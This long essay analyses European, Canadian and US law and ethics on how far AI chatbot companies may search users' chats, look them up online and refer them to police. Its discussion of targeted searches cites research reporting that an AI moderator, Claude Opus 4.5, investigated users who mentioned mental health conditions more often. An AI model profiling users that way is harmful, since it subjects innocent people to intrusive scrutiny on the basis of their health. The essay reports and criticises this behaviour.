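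In September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, proposed going further and allowing general retention of traffic and location data under the same kind of strict separation (CJEU, *Retention of electronic communications data*, 2026). He still thought the Belgian law in the case was disproportionate, partly because it let companies decide which data to keep and for how long. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who had not ruled by late November. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, object that he would let governments keep everyone's data and rely on later safeguards, although the court has always treated keeping data and looking at it as separate intrusions.

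Strict separation would be hard with chats because a single message can contain a name, an illness and a threat, and a reviewer can't read one without seeing the others.

Other recent judgments differ in how much they allow. EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France's police profiling* describes a March 2026 ruling in which the CJEU found that French rules on taking suspects' fingerprints and photographs did not meet the standard of strict necessity. By contrast, eucrim's *ECJ* reports that in a Czech case the court was more willing than its adviser to let the police store biometric and genetic data. The law on mass retention may also change, since the European Commission is considering new legislation, according to Vidal (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service. It is hard to predict how the CJEU would rule on a chatbot's search of its users,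 but the court has consistently asked what the data reveal, how many people the measure affects and what connects them to the danger.

### Is a narrower search always better?

In *Just Surveillance?* (2014), the philosopher Kevin Macnish adapts the principles that theorists use to judge wars. Some concern the decision to begin surveillance. The watcher needs a just cause, the right intention, and proper authority, and the surveillance must be necessary and proportionate and have a reasonable chance of success. Others concern how the watcher carries it out. The main addition here is discrimination, which in war means distinguishing soldiers from civilians and in surveillance means distinguishing people who have made themselves legitimate targets from people who haven't.

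Several of these overlap with the legal test, but authority and discrimination add something. A search of the man's chats might have a good cause and a fair chance of success, but an AI company still might not be the right body to carry it out. Discrimination also applies within his account. His sister may appear in it because he asked how to support her through an illness, and she has done nothing to justify anyone reading about it. But the analogy with war shouldn't make the rules stricter than they need to be. It makes sense to require that a war or a year-long search be a last resort, but it would be excessive to require the same before software checks the previous three messages.

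In *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance* (2014), Katerina Hadjimatheou argues that narrow searches aren't always easier to justify, although the principle of discrimination seems to favour them. She says that in many cases untargeted surveillance treats people less like suspects. A passenger whom guards pull out of an airport queue has a reason to feel accused that they wouldn't have if everyone walked through a scanner. She also thinks that screening everyone often deters people better than profiling, since nobody can escape it by looking respectable.

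Her argument creates a problem for a moderator that searches only after a trigger, because the trigger may pick out some groups much more often than others. For example, a moderator with the tendency that Yildirim found in Claude Opus 4.5 would investigate people more often if they had mentioned a mental health condition. If software applied the same light check to everyone, it would at least not single these people out at that point.

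But airport scanners reveal very little, and a traveller would feel differently if the guards read every passenger's diary. Hadjimatheou's argument therefore supports shallow checks on everyone better than it supports deep ones. Screening everyone also doesn't remove the stigma for the people it flags. The passenger system covered everyone, but staff then looked closely at particular people, most of whom it had flagged by mistake.

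Secrecy also complicates the comparison. A passenger in the queue can see who has been stopped, but the man with the blocked number may never learn that someone read his chats. A secret search spares him public embarrassment, but he can't explain himself. If the company keeps a record of the investigation, the next reviewer may start with a worse opinion of him.

Hadjimatheou thinks untargeted surveillance is likely to do best when it enforces the rules of a particular activity or institution, and that targeted surveillance is usually better for enforcing the law. This fits AI moderators quite well. Software can check everyone's requests against the rules of the service, as a library's alarm checks every bag. When the company considers reporting someone to the police, it should have a reason to look at that person.

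### Can anyone weigh privacy against safety?

Some legal scholars think the test's last stage, balancing, is a mistake. In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), Stavros Tsakyrakis argues that balancing assumes a common scale for values that have none. He also thinks it hides the moral question of whether an interest should count at all, because even a bad reason gets some weight. In *Proportionality, Balancing, and the Cult of Constitutional Rights Scholarship* (2010), Grégoire Webber raises the related objection that talk of weights makes a moral and political choice look technical. Ríos Carrillo groups such arguments under the "problem of comparability" in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*.

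Tsakyrakis's point about bad reasons matters for a company. After the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, a manager at OpenAI could easily count avoiding another lawsuit as a benefit of reading more chats. Users should not lose privacy because the company is worried about its legal bills. The test's first stage can exclude that benefit, but only if the people applying it are honest about their aim.

In reply to the claim about a common scale, Alexy argues that judges don't have to compare privacy with safety directly, because they compare how important each one is under the constitution, and a crude scale is enough for that. His example is a German satirical magazine that called a paraplegic army officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with free speech. It thought that the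 first insult did only moderate or light harm, since the magazine had made similar jokes about other people, but that the second was a serious humiliation. So the magazine had to pay only for the second insult. The court had no unit for measuring dignity against free speech, but it gave reasons that other people could examine and dispute.

Judges can often make such comparisons in extreme cases, even when they can't make finer ones. The philosopher Ruth Chang observes that people who can't say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the greater artist can still rank either above a terrible painter. Similarly, reading one more message to stop a likely murder is clearly worth it, while reading a year of chats to catch a spammer is clearly not. The cases in between are harder, and the formula at least allows for this by permitting stalemates.

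*On Apples and Oranges*, a comment on a paper by Niels Petersen, offers another reply, that the critics' alternatives are either unconvincing or proportionality under another name. A company that gave up balancing would still have to decide when to open somebody's chat history. It could adopt a fixed rule, such as never reading old chats without an explicit threat, but it would have to balance the same interests when choosing the rule. A fixed rule does have the advantage that a frightened reviewer can't reason his way to an exception.

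Alexy's reply is weaker for a company than for a court, though, because he relies on a constitution that both sides accept as their common point of view. An AI company has terms of service that it wrote and can change, and its users live in dozens of countries and may disagree widely about how much their privacy matters.

### Why should a company follow a test for governments?

The simplest answer is that a chatbot company shouldn't have to pass this test. Constitutions mainly restrain governments because governments can imprison people and are hard to leave. A chatbot company can close an account, but its users can go to a competitor. The company also has freedoms of its own, including some freedom to decide whom it serves. We don't expect a shopkeeper to pass a four-stage legal test before watching a customer who is acting strangely. If a company had to justify every look at an account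 by the standard a court applies to a wiretap, it might stop looking, and people like the ex-girlfriend would be less safe.

The other answer is that the test limits power over people, and some companies have a great deal of it. Many people tell ChatGPT things they would never tell the police. A company can also prompt the state to use its power against someone. OpenAI reported a Brazilian farmer who ended up in custody, and by then it probably mattered little to him that a private company had read his messages first.

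German courts have taken a middle position. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a nationwide stadium ban that clubs had imposed on a football fan after a fight, although prosecutors had dropped the case against him. But the court said that a business that is open to the general public, and so controls access to an important part of social life, needs an objective reason to exclude someone and should normally hear that person's side. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to Facebook. It ruled that the company could enforce its own rules on hate speech, but had to tell users before blocking their accounts, give a reason and let them respond.

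Those courts balanced the rights of both sides without treating the companies as small governments, which seems about right for AI moderators. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires many online services to apply their restrictions proportionately, and data-protection law imposes separate duties on companies that handle personal data. Even where no law requires the test, a company has good reason to use it before referring a user, since a referral exposes an innocent user to much the same harm as a police investigation. When the only result is a more cautious answer based on the current conversation, a quick check that the caution is reasonable should be enough.

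A company that adopts the test on its own still lacks two safeguards that the CJEU requires of governments. The first is clear and precise rules, set in advance, about when a search may happen and how far it may go. OpenAI could publish most of these rules without helping attackers, for example by saying how many months of chats its reviewers may open. The second is independent review. A court can overrule a government that gives too little weight to privacy, but nobody outside OpenAI has to agree when its staff decide that a year of someone's chats is worth reading.

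## What does data-protection law allow a company to search?

European data-protection law probably allows a company to run software over a user's recent messages to look for threats. It gives less support for letting an employee read a year of chats, and less still for looking the user up on the open web. Lawyers must infer much of this from cases about advertising, credit scores and facial recognition. Some points are settled, others are disputed, and many rules are clear but untested on AI moderators.

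### What a company needs before it searches

The main law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Almost anything a company does with information about a person counts as "processing", including storing it and running software on it. So a search needs a justification even if no employee sees the text.

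Two GDPR principles matter most to a moderator. Purpose limitation allows a company to collect personal data only for specific, stated purposes, and bars it from reusing the data in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits the company to using only the data it needs for those purposes.

Suppose the man who asked how to find an address signed up to a chatbot whose privacy notice listed preventing violence as a purpose. The company can then say that it always meant to check his messages for threats. If the notice mentioned only answering questions and improving the service, the company would have to show that checking for threats is compatible with those purposes. That would be difficult when the check could lead to a police visit, because the company would have to consider how sensitive the messages are and what could happen to him.

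The same principles limit how far back a search can go. In 2024, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the EU's highest court ruled that Meta could not use all the data it had on a person for targeted advertising without limits on the data's age or type. Preventing a murder is a much better reason to use personal data than advertising, but a moderator's search with no time limit would still be hard to defend.

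The company also needs one of six legal bases. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's use of data, the CJEU treated this list as exhaustive and interpreted the bases other than consent narrowly.

| Legal basis | Could it support a moderator's search? | Status for AI moderators |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Not if the company buries it in the terms of service | Settled |
| Contract | Only if the service can't work without the search | Rule settled, but untested on safety screening |
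| Legal obligation | It could support a report that the law requires | Disputed, because it's unclear which duties cover chatbots |
| Vital interests | Perhaps, after a specific threat to someone's life | Untested |
| Public task | Probably not, since it mainly serves public bodies | Untested |
| Legitimate interests | Yes, if the search passes a three-part test | Accepted in principle, but its limits are untested |

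Consent is a weak basis for a search, even though every user accepts the terms of service. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Few people read a safety clause on the ninth page of the terms, and they can't use the chatbot without accepting it. Even valid consent wouldn't suit a moderator, because users may withdraw it at any time, and someone planning an attack could do so to prevent the search.

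The company could argue instead that screening is part of its contract with the user. The CJEU accepts this argument only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to what the company has promised in the contract. It isn't enough for the processing to be useful or mentioned in the contract. A chatbot can answer a question about addresses without searching last winter's chats. The EU's data-protection authorities similarly say in their guidance that fraud prevention usually goes beyond what a contract with a customer needs.

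The vital-interests basis applies when someone's life is at risk. In the Facebook case, the court ruled that a social network could not use this basis to collect data in a purely abstract and preventive way. That seems to rule out using it to search everyone in case one of them is violent. A reviewer who has just read that a man will shoot his ex-girlfriend tonight has a much stronger case for relying on it.

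### Two searches under the legitimate-interests test

That leaves legitimate interests as the legal basis for most routine screening. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, reports that data-protection authorities have accepted in numerous decisions that this basis can cover developing and using AI. The EU's Court of Justice requires that the company or someone else have a legitimate interest, that the processing be necessary for that interest, and that the user's rights not outweigh it.

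To search the account history of the man whose ex-girlfriend blocked his number, the company can cite its legitimate interest in not helping a stalker and her legitimate interest in her own safety. But it should have told him about the interest it relies on when it collected his data, so a secret screening programme is hard to defend legally.

The second condition is similar to the necessity stage of the proportionality test. The milder options, such as refusing to give out the address or having software search for her name, are therefore again a reason not to read the whole year.

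The third condition depends on the circumstances, including what users reasonably expect. Most people probably expect a chatbot company to run some automated checks for abuse, but fewer would expect an employee to read about their sister's illness because they asked an ambiguous question. The automated check of recent messages therefore probably meets the condition, but the full reading probably doesn't. An explicit threat would justify a deeper search, at least of messages related to it.

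Unlike the proportionality test, the GDPR also gives users a right to object. If the man objects, the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override his interests, and a credible threat against his ex-girlfriend would surely qualify. The right doesn't help him, though, if he doesn't know about the search.

If the company wants to search the web for him, its interest is the same, but necessity is harder to show. In the Facebook case, the court accepted that keeping a network secure could be a legitimate interest, but told the German court to check whether Meta needed data from outside Facebook to do it. A moderator would similarly need to explain why the chats weren't enough.

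The balance also favors the company less. Someone who posts about his crime novel for others to read doesn't expect a chatbot company to compare the post with his private questions. If the author is another man with the same name, the company has investigated someone who may never have used its service. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. A company that gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned must normally tell that person within a month, unless doing so would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data.

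A web search prompted by one ambiguous question would probably fail this test. A search to identify a woman whom a user has threatened to kill that evening might pass, but neither conclusion has been tested.

### Data from other services and public websites

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* began in 2019, when Germany's competition authority stopped Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data from its other services and from outside websites without proper consent. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) noted that people can use each of Meta's services separately, under a separate agreement, so combining the data didn't appear necessary for providing Facebook. According to Matheson's *CJEU ruling on the intersection of data protection and competition law*, the court was also concerned that the processing was "particularly extensive" because it covered potentially unlimited data.

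A company that owns a chatbot, an email service and a social network can't assume that ownership lets it search all three. The law is settled on this point for personalized advertising but untested for safety. A threat in a chatbot conversation is a better reason to check another service than selling more adverts, so a court might allow a narrow check. It might also object less to a search across two accounts on the same chatbot, especially when the company is only enforcing a ban.

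Data-protection law also applies to public posts. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from public websites to build a facial-recognition tool, which it sold to police forces. Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They rejected the idea that a company may collect photographs for any purpose just because anyone can see them.

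These decisions settle, at least among European regulators, that the GDPR still protects public data, but not whether a moderator may read one suspect's posts. Clearview collected photos of people with no connection to any investigation and turned their faces into biometric data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. A search for one man's posts about his ex-girlfriend is much smaller and has a reason. But a moderator that looked up everyone who asked about an address would be closer to what Clearview did.

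Regulators have had more trouble enforcing their decisions against Clearview, an American company. A British tribunal cancelled a £7.5 million fine in 2023 because it thought the regulator had no jurisdiction over Clearview's work for foreign police, but a higher tribunal rejected that reasoning in 2025.

### May the company tell the police?

A company may be allowed to read a message but have no clear basis for reporting it. *European Court of Justice in Facebook ruling clarifies interplay between EU competition* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, concludes that companies cannot, as a matter of principle, use their own legitimate interests to justify giving data to law enforcement. The court reasoned that fighting crime is unrelated to Meta's commercial activity.

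Applying this ruling to every referral would seem to conflict with the GDPR's introductory text, which describes reporting possible crimes or threats to public security, in individual cases, as a legitimate interest. The court was considering Meta's routine collection and combination of data, so one way to reconcile the two is to allow a referral about a particular threat but not a general programme of gathering evidence for the police. The ruling isn't explicit about this distinction, and the point remains disputed.

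A company could also try the public-interest basis or rely on the police's interests, but Clifford Chance calls both untested. Reporting to police outside the EU is harder to justify. OpenAI's report about the Brazilian farmer went through the FBI, and a report about a user in France sent the same way would also have to satisfy the GDPR's rules on sending data abroad.

### Health information and accusations of crime

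Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain sensitive data, including data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions, unless a listed exception applies. A company's legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. The exception for vital interests applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so it wouldn't cover data about most people who threaten an ex-girlfriend.

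This creates a serious problem for searches of account history. The CJEU held that the prohibition applies even if the company isn't looking for sensitive information or the information is wrong. It also covers information about people other than the user. If a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Judging by Karnam and colleagues' figures, a year of chats will nearly always contain health information.

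On a strict reading, then, no company could search a whole history without explicit consent or a law that authorizes the search. But the same reading would also restrict the chatbot's ordinary work, since it can't answer questions about a rash without processing health data. A court seems unlikely to require a chatbot to ignore every illness, or a moderator to ignore every death threat that mentions depression. It is therefore disputed how far Article 9 restricts safety searches. A company is legally safer if its software returns only passages about the threat, though the software still has to process the rest of the history.

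One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". According to the CJEU, the person must have clearly chosen to make the information available to everyone, for example through privacy settings. Posts by the man's sister about his illness don't count, because he didn't publish them. A post he shared only with friends doesn't count either.

Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a private company may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or when EU or national law authorizes it. A court record of the man's earlier conviction for stalking clearly falls under this rule. The company's own note that he "may be planning an assault" is a less clear case. Britain's version of the rule expressly includes alleged offences, but the GDPR's text isn't explicit about them. If suspicions count, a law must authorize every file that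 a moderator keeps on a possible attacker, and whether one does may differ from one EU country to another.

### When a risk score becomes a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, makes it riskier for a company to try to avoid this rule by having an employee click the final button.

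SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A woman identified in the judgment as OQ couldn't get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the details secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions.

The CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself a decision. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank didn't know how the score was calculated. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depended on the German court's finding about how heavily banks relied on the scores.

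The same finding could matter for a moderator. Suppose software gives each user a violence score, and reviewers ban 98 of every 100 people it flags. The software might be very accurate, but if the reviewers spend ten seconds on each case and see only the score, a court could decide that the software is making the bans. By contrast, the staff who check airline passengers reject most of the software's matches, so they clearly do more than approve its suggestions.

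A Dutch case is closer to moderation. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and in 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam decided that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers lost their income, so the effect on them was obviously significant. Losing access to a chatbot may not be significant, but a referral to the police surely is, and so is losing an account that holds ten years of email. Courts have settled that a score can count as a decision, but they have not tested when a moderator's score does.

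If Article 22 applies, an automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the user's explicit consent. Users normally have the right to human review, to give their side and to challenge the decision. They can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that trade secrecy doesn't automatically excuse a company from giving a useful explanation. OpenAI could probably comply without publishing the exact words that trigger a flag, but telling a user only that "our systems detected a violation" might not be enough.

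### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act stops governments from imposing a general duty on companies to monitor users or search for illegal activity. Companies may still choose to monitor all their users or search for illegal activity if they comply with the GDPR and other laws.

It's harder to say which parts of the act cover chatbots. Many of its duties apply to hosting services, which store information that users provide, at their request. A chatbot may qualify because it saves users' conversations, but people mainly use it to get answers, so the storage may be only incidental. Stricter duties apply to online platforms, which also make users' content available to the public.

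| Duty | Who has it | Does it cover chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | Hosting services | Disputed |
| Give reasons for suspending or closing an account | Hosting services | Disputed |
| Offer an internal appeal and accept the use of outside dispute bodies | Online platforms, with exceptions for small companies | Probably not for private chats, but perhaps for features that publish users' content |

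In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, well above the 45 million at which the European Commission can place a search engine under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules. But even if the Commission did so, someone OpenAI banned over a private conversation wouldn't automatically have the appeal rights of a Facebook user.

The duty to report threats could substantially affect referrals. It applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. OpenAI's own standard for a referral, an imminent and credible risk of harm, seems higher. If ChatGPT is a hosting service, OpenAI may have to report some EU users whom it would otherwise only ban. A legal duty would also give OpenAI a clearer GDPR basis for the report than legitimate interests does.

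A company that searches more will become aware of more threats and so will have to report more people, even though the reporting duty doesn't require it to look for suspects. This gives a cautious company some reason to search less, which can't be what the EU wanted. It also means a company can't treat a wide search as a private precaution with no consequences for users.

### The AI Act's ban on predicting crime

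Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using software to evaluate aspects of a person, such as behaviour or health. Amendments approved in 2026 kept the act's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

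An exception covers AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if the assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. In the former Goldman Sachs analyst's case, the harassing messages on the woman's phone were facts of this kind. His written threats probably were too, since threatening someone can itself be a crime.

A system that predicted violence from loneliness, depression and an interest in guns would look much more like what the ban describes. Yildirim's results suggest that a moderator could come to rely on such traits even if nobody told it to.

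Whether the ban applies to a private moderator is disputed. Its wording isn't limited to the police, and under the European Commission's guidance it can cover companies that act for the police or have a legal duty to assess the risk of certain crimes. The guidance excludes companies that profile customers in their ordinary business to protect their own interests, if predicting crime is only incidental. A moderator that decides whether someone broke the rules is therefore probably outside the ban. But OpenAI's reviewers also assess whether a user may carry out an act of violence, which is harder to call incidental. The company is probably best protected if a person makes that judgment and bases it on what the user has said and done.

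### Message scanning and changes to the GDPR

Another EU law protects the confidentiality of messages between people, but a temporary exception lets companies scan them for child sexual abuse material. Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026) gives Outlook, Gmail and Instagram as examples of services that can use the exception.

The exception ran out on 3 April 2026. On 23 July EU governments approved a two-year extension, according to B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026). Most members of the European Parliament who voted on 9 July had opposed it, but they fell short of the 360 votes needed to block it. Scanning remains voluntary, and the exception doesn't cover encrypted messages. It lasts until 2028 while lawmakers negotiate permanent rules, as CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reports.

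This exception wouldn't let Instagram search everyone's private messages for signs of stalking, because it covers only child sexual abuse. A chatbot company may not need the exception, because the confidentiality rule protects communication between people and a conversation with a chatbot has only one person in it. This argument is untested, and it gets more complicated when several friends share a chat with an AI assistant.

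The GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that EU governments had agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. They would also let companies train AI on personal data under the legitimate-interests basis, with a right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament is expected to agree on its own position in February, after which it can negotiate with the governments.

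The Commission had also wanted to loosen Article 22. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomed the removal of this change in an early draft from the governments. Until the EU adopts an amendment, companies have to follow the existing text. Even if adopted, the proposal on training would do little to settle what moderators may search, because training a model on millions of messages is a different purpose from investigating the person who wrote one of them.

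### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, makes it fairly easy to report a dangerous user. A company may disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. It must then tell the user in writing without delay. The company may also contact the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit.

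These provisions permit disclosure but don't require it. Privacy law probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from calling the police about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 if reviewers had concluded there was an emergency. The text doesn't specify how close an attack must be, so OpenAI's requirement for imminent planning was stricter than the law's wording. Courts haven't yet tested how "emergency" applies to months of violent chats with no date or target.

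PIPEDA provides less support for a broad search before anyone finds a threat. Even with a user's consent, a company may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Federal and provincial regulators relied on similar principles in 2021, when they found that Clearview's collection of public photographs was illegal mass surveillance. But the law on public data is still developing. In 2025 an Alberta court upheld the finding that Clearview's purpose was unreasonable but ruled that the province's definition of "publicly available" information was too narrow and restricted free expression.

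Federal ministers have criticized OpenAI, and British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating the company and has ordered it to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

The commissioner, Michael Harvey, is unlikely to think the answer is simply to collect more data. In his *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit* (2026), given the day before the court challenge became public, he complained that companies scrape and process people's information, often without their consent or knowledge. Canadian regulators have also shown they will apply existing law to chatbots. In June the federal commissioner found that sexual deepfakes made by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had broken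 privacy law (The Canadian Press, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026).

OpenAI may be right that some of the documents are beyond the commissioner's powers. But if it wins, the public will find it harder to learn what OpenAI's reviewers read in June 2025, and whether the law or only company policy kept them from calling the police.

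## How much suspicion should a search require?

US law lets a chatbot company search its users' conversations without suspecting anyone, because the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies only to the government. Police usually need evidence about a person before they search, and more evidence for a more intrusive search. A company would do well to follow the same approach, as long as it doesn't treat having a lot of data about a user as evidence against them.

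### From a hunch to probable cause

Officers need no suspicion to look at whatever is in plain view on a street or to ask a passer-by a question.

The next level, reasonable suspicion, comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). A Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop and peering into its window, about a dozen times between them. He thought they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them, patted down John Terry's coat and found a pistol. The Supreme Court upheld the stop and the pat-down, although the detective didn't have enough evidence for an arrest. An officer needs "specific and articulable facts", not just a hunch. Each fact can be innocent on its own, as each walk past the window was, if together they justify a closer look.

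The man who asked how to find an address, and whose ex-girlfriend had blocked his number, is a borderline case. Plenty of people whose numbers have been blocked need an address to serve legal papers. His question about following a car without being noticed would probably justify a search, but he asked it from a second account. The moderator would have to open that account to see the question, so the question can't be its reason for opening it.

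Officers need probable cause for an arrest and for most full searches. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an anonymous letter saying that Sue and Lance Gates sold drugs. It also said that she would drive their car to Florida and that he would fly down and drive it back loaded with them. The letter alone wasn't enough for a warrant. The police then confirmed that he had flown to Florida and started driving north the next morning, and the Supreme Court decided that the letter and these details together gave a "fair probability" of finding evidence.

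Courts refuse to turn these standards into percentages. When McCauliff surveyed federal judges in 1982, they put probable cause at about 45% on average and reasonable suspicion at about 30%. In the invented service with 100 million users, a flagged user has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, or 8.8% if a search finds something suspicious. A company that required a 30% or 45% chance that a user was dangerous would leave alone nearly everyone it flagged.

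A warrant must also describe what the police may search. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an older formula that a search should be "carefully tailored to its justifications". Strong evidence that a man threatened his ex-girlfriend in March would let officers look for messages about her, but not read everything he has typed since he opened the account.

### Why the Fourth Amendment rarely binds a company

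In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal drug agents. An agent reopened the parcel and tested the powder, which was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the employees' search didn't fall under the Fourth Amendment because they were private citizens, and that the agent didn't need a warrant to look again at what they had already found.

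The police can't go much further than the company did, though. A filter at the email provider AOL recognized one of four images attached to Walter Ackerman's email as child sexual abuse material, and AOL sent the email to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such material. According to Courthouse News, nobody at AOL had viewed any of the files, but NCMEC opened the email and all four attachments. In *United States v. Ackerman*, Gorsuch (2016), then an appeals judge, treated NCMEC as part of the government or its agent. NCMEC had therefore carried out a new search. The Tenth Circuit (2020), the same appeals court, later noted that its first ruling had left "hard questions" open, including whether Ackerman lost his privacy rights by giving the email to AOL.

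In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court reached a similar result even though the police opened only the flagged files. Google's software had matched four attachments to images its employees had seen before, but none of them had looked at Wilson's copies. Other appeals courts have accepted a reliable match in place of a person viewing the file, so the law differs across the country.

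An AI moderator's judgment about violence is much less reliable than a match with a known image. So if software flagged a year of chats and the company sent them to the police unread, the police would have a weak argument for reading them without a warrant. If staff had read three threatening messages, the police could probably read those three without one. This protects the rest of the user's history, but unfortunately it also means that the more private conversations staff read, the more the police can read without a warrant.

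#### A legal duty to search

A company can become an agent of the state if the government requires or strongly encourages its search. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to railway companies' drug and alcohol tests of their workers, including some tests that federal rules permitted but did not require. The government had removed legal obstacles to those tests and made clear that it wanted them done and wanted the results.

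Defendants have tried to apply this reasoning to online services. In a case before the Tenth Circuit (2025), a man named Rosenschein claimed that Microsoft and a chat service were acting for NCMEC when they scanned his images. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that challenges to the reporting law have generally failed because, as one appeals court put it, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". Companies must report child sexual abuse material that they find, but may choose not to look for it.

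If a law made chatbot companies search every account for violent plans, courts might treat those searches as government searches. They might then exclude any evidence the searches produced unless the government could justify searching people without suspicion. The same problem could arise without such a law if the FBI routinely told a company whose chats to open.

### What Chatrie means for chat histories

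The *Chatrie* case began when a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia in 2019. The police had no suspect, so they got a warrant requiring Google to hand over location records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous records for 19 users. The police chose nine of them for a longer look, then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

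On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The court relied mainly on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which it ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain a week of someone's location records from a phone company.

The government argued that two hours of records were too few to count as a search. The court replied that even a short period can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that whether the police have searched doesn't depend on how much information they get. The court also said it didn't matter that Google held the records. Under the older "third-party doctrine", people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a bank or phone company. The court refused to apply this rule to people who were just "doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

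That reasoning probably covers chatbot histories too, although the case wasn't about them. The court compared location records with emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. A year of chats is at least as personal. In 2025 de Mello Barreto thought the main weakness in the case for protecting chats was that people choose to type them, whereas a phone company collects location data automatically. *Chatrie* greatly weakens that objection, because the court rejected the government's argument that Google's users had chosen to turn the location service on.

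The court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled against at least its last two steps. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down" the list, without saying how. They had first asked for more data on all 19 users and reduced the number only because Google insisted.

OpenAI's process has a similar weakness, because the company hasn't said what additional evidence justifies moving from a review to a deeper investigation. *Chatrie* doesn't bind companies, but Jackson's objection still applies to them as a matter of fairness.

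After the ruling, the police would probably need a warrant to demand the chats, except in an emergency, but the company can read them without any suspicion and, in some cases, give them to the police voluntarily.

### When a company may or must tell the police

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main limit on companies volunteering chats. It generally stops them from disclosing the contents of messages they carry or store for the public, but it lets them look at what is on their own systems. An emergency exception allows a company to tell the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay". The exception covers only communications relating to the emergency, so a threat against an ex-girlfriend doesn't justify sending the police everything the user has said about his health.

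OpenAI's former referral standard was close to this exception, but its newer criteria are looser. That makes sense after Tumbler Ridge, although the further a referral is from an emergency, the more OpenAI has to rely on another justification, such as the user's consent. As de Mello Barreto notes, companies usually seek consent through their privacy policies, and it's often questionable whether that is enough.

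It isn't settled whether the act covers chatbots, since Congress wrote it decades before today's chatbots existed. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the act, along with privacy and the police investigation, when it asked a court to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats secret. Judge Jacqueline Corley allowed only limited redactions and observed that neither the Canadian police nor the provincial government had asked for secrecy.

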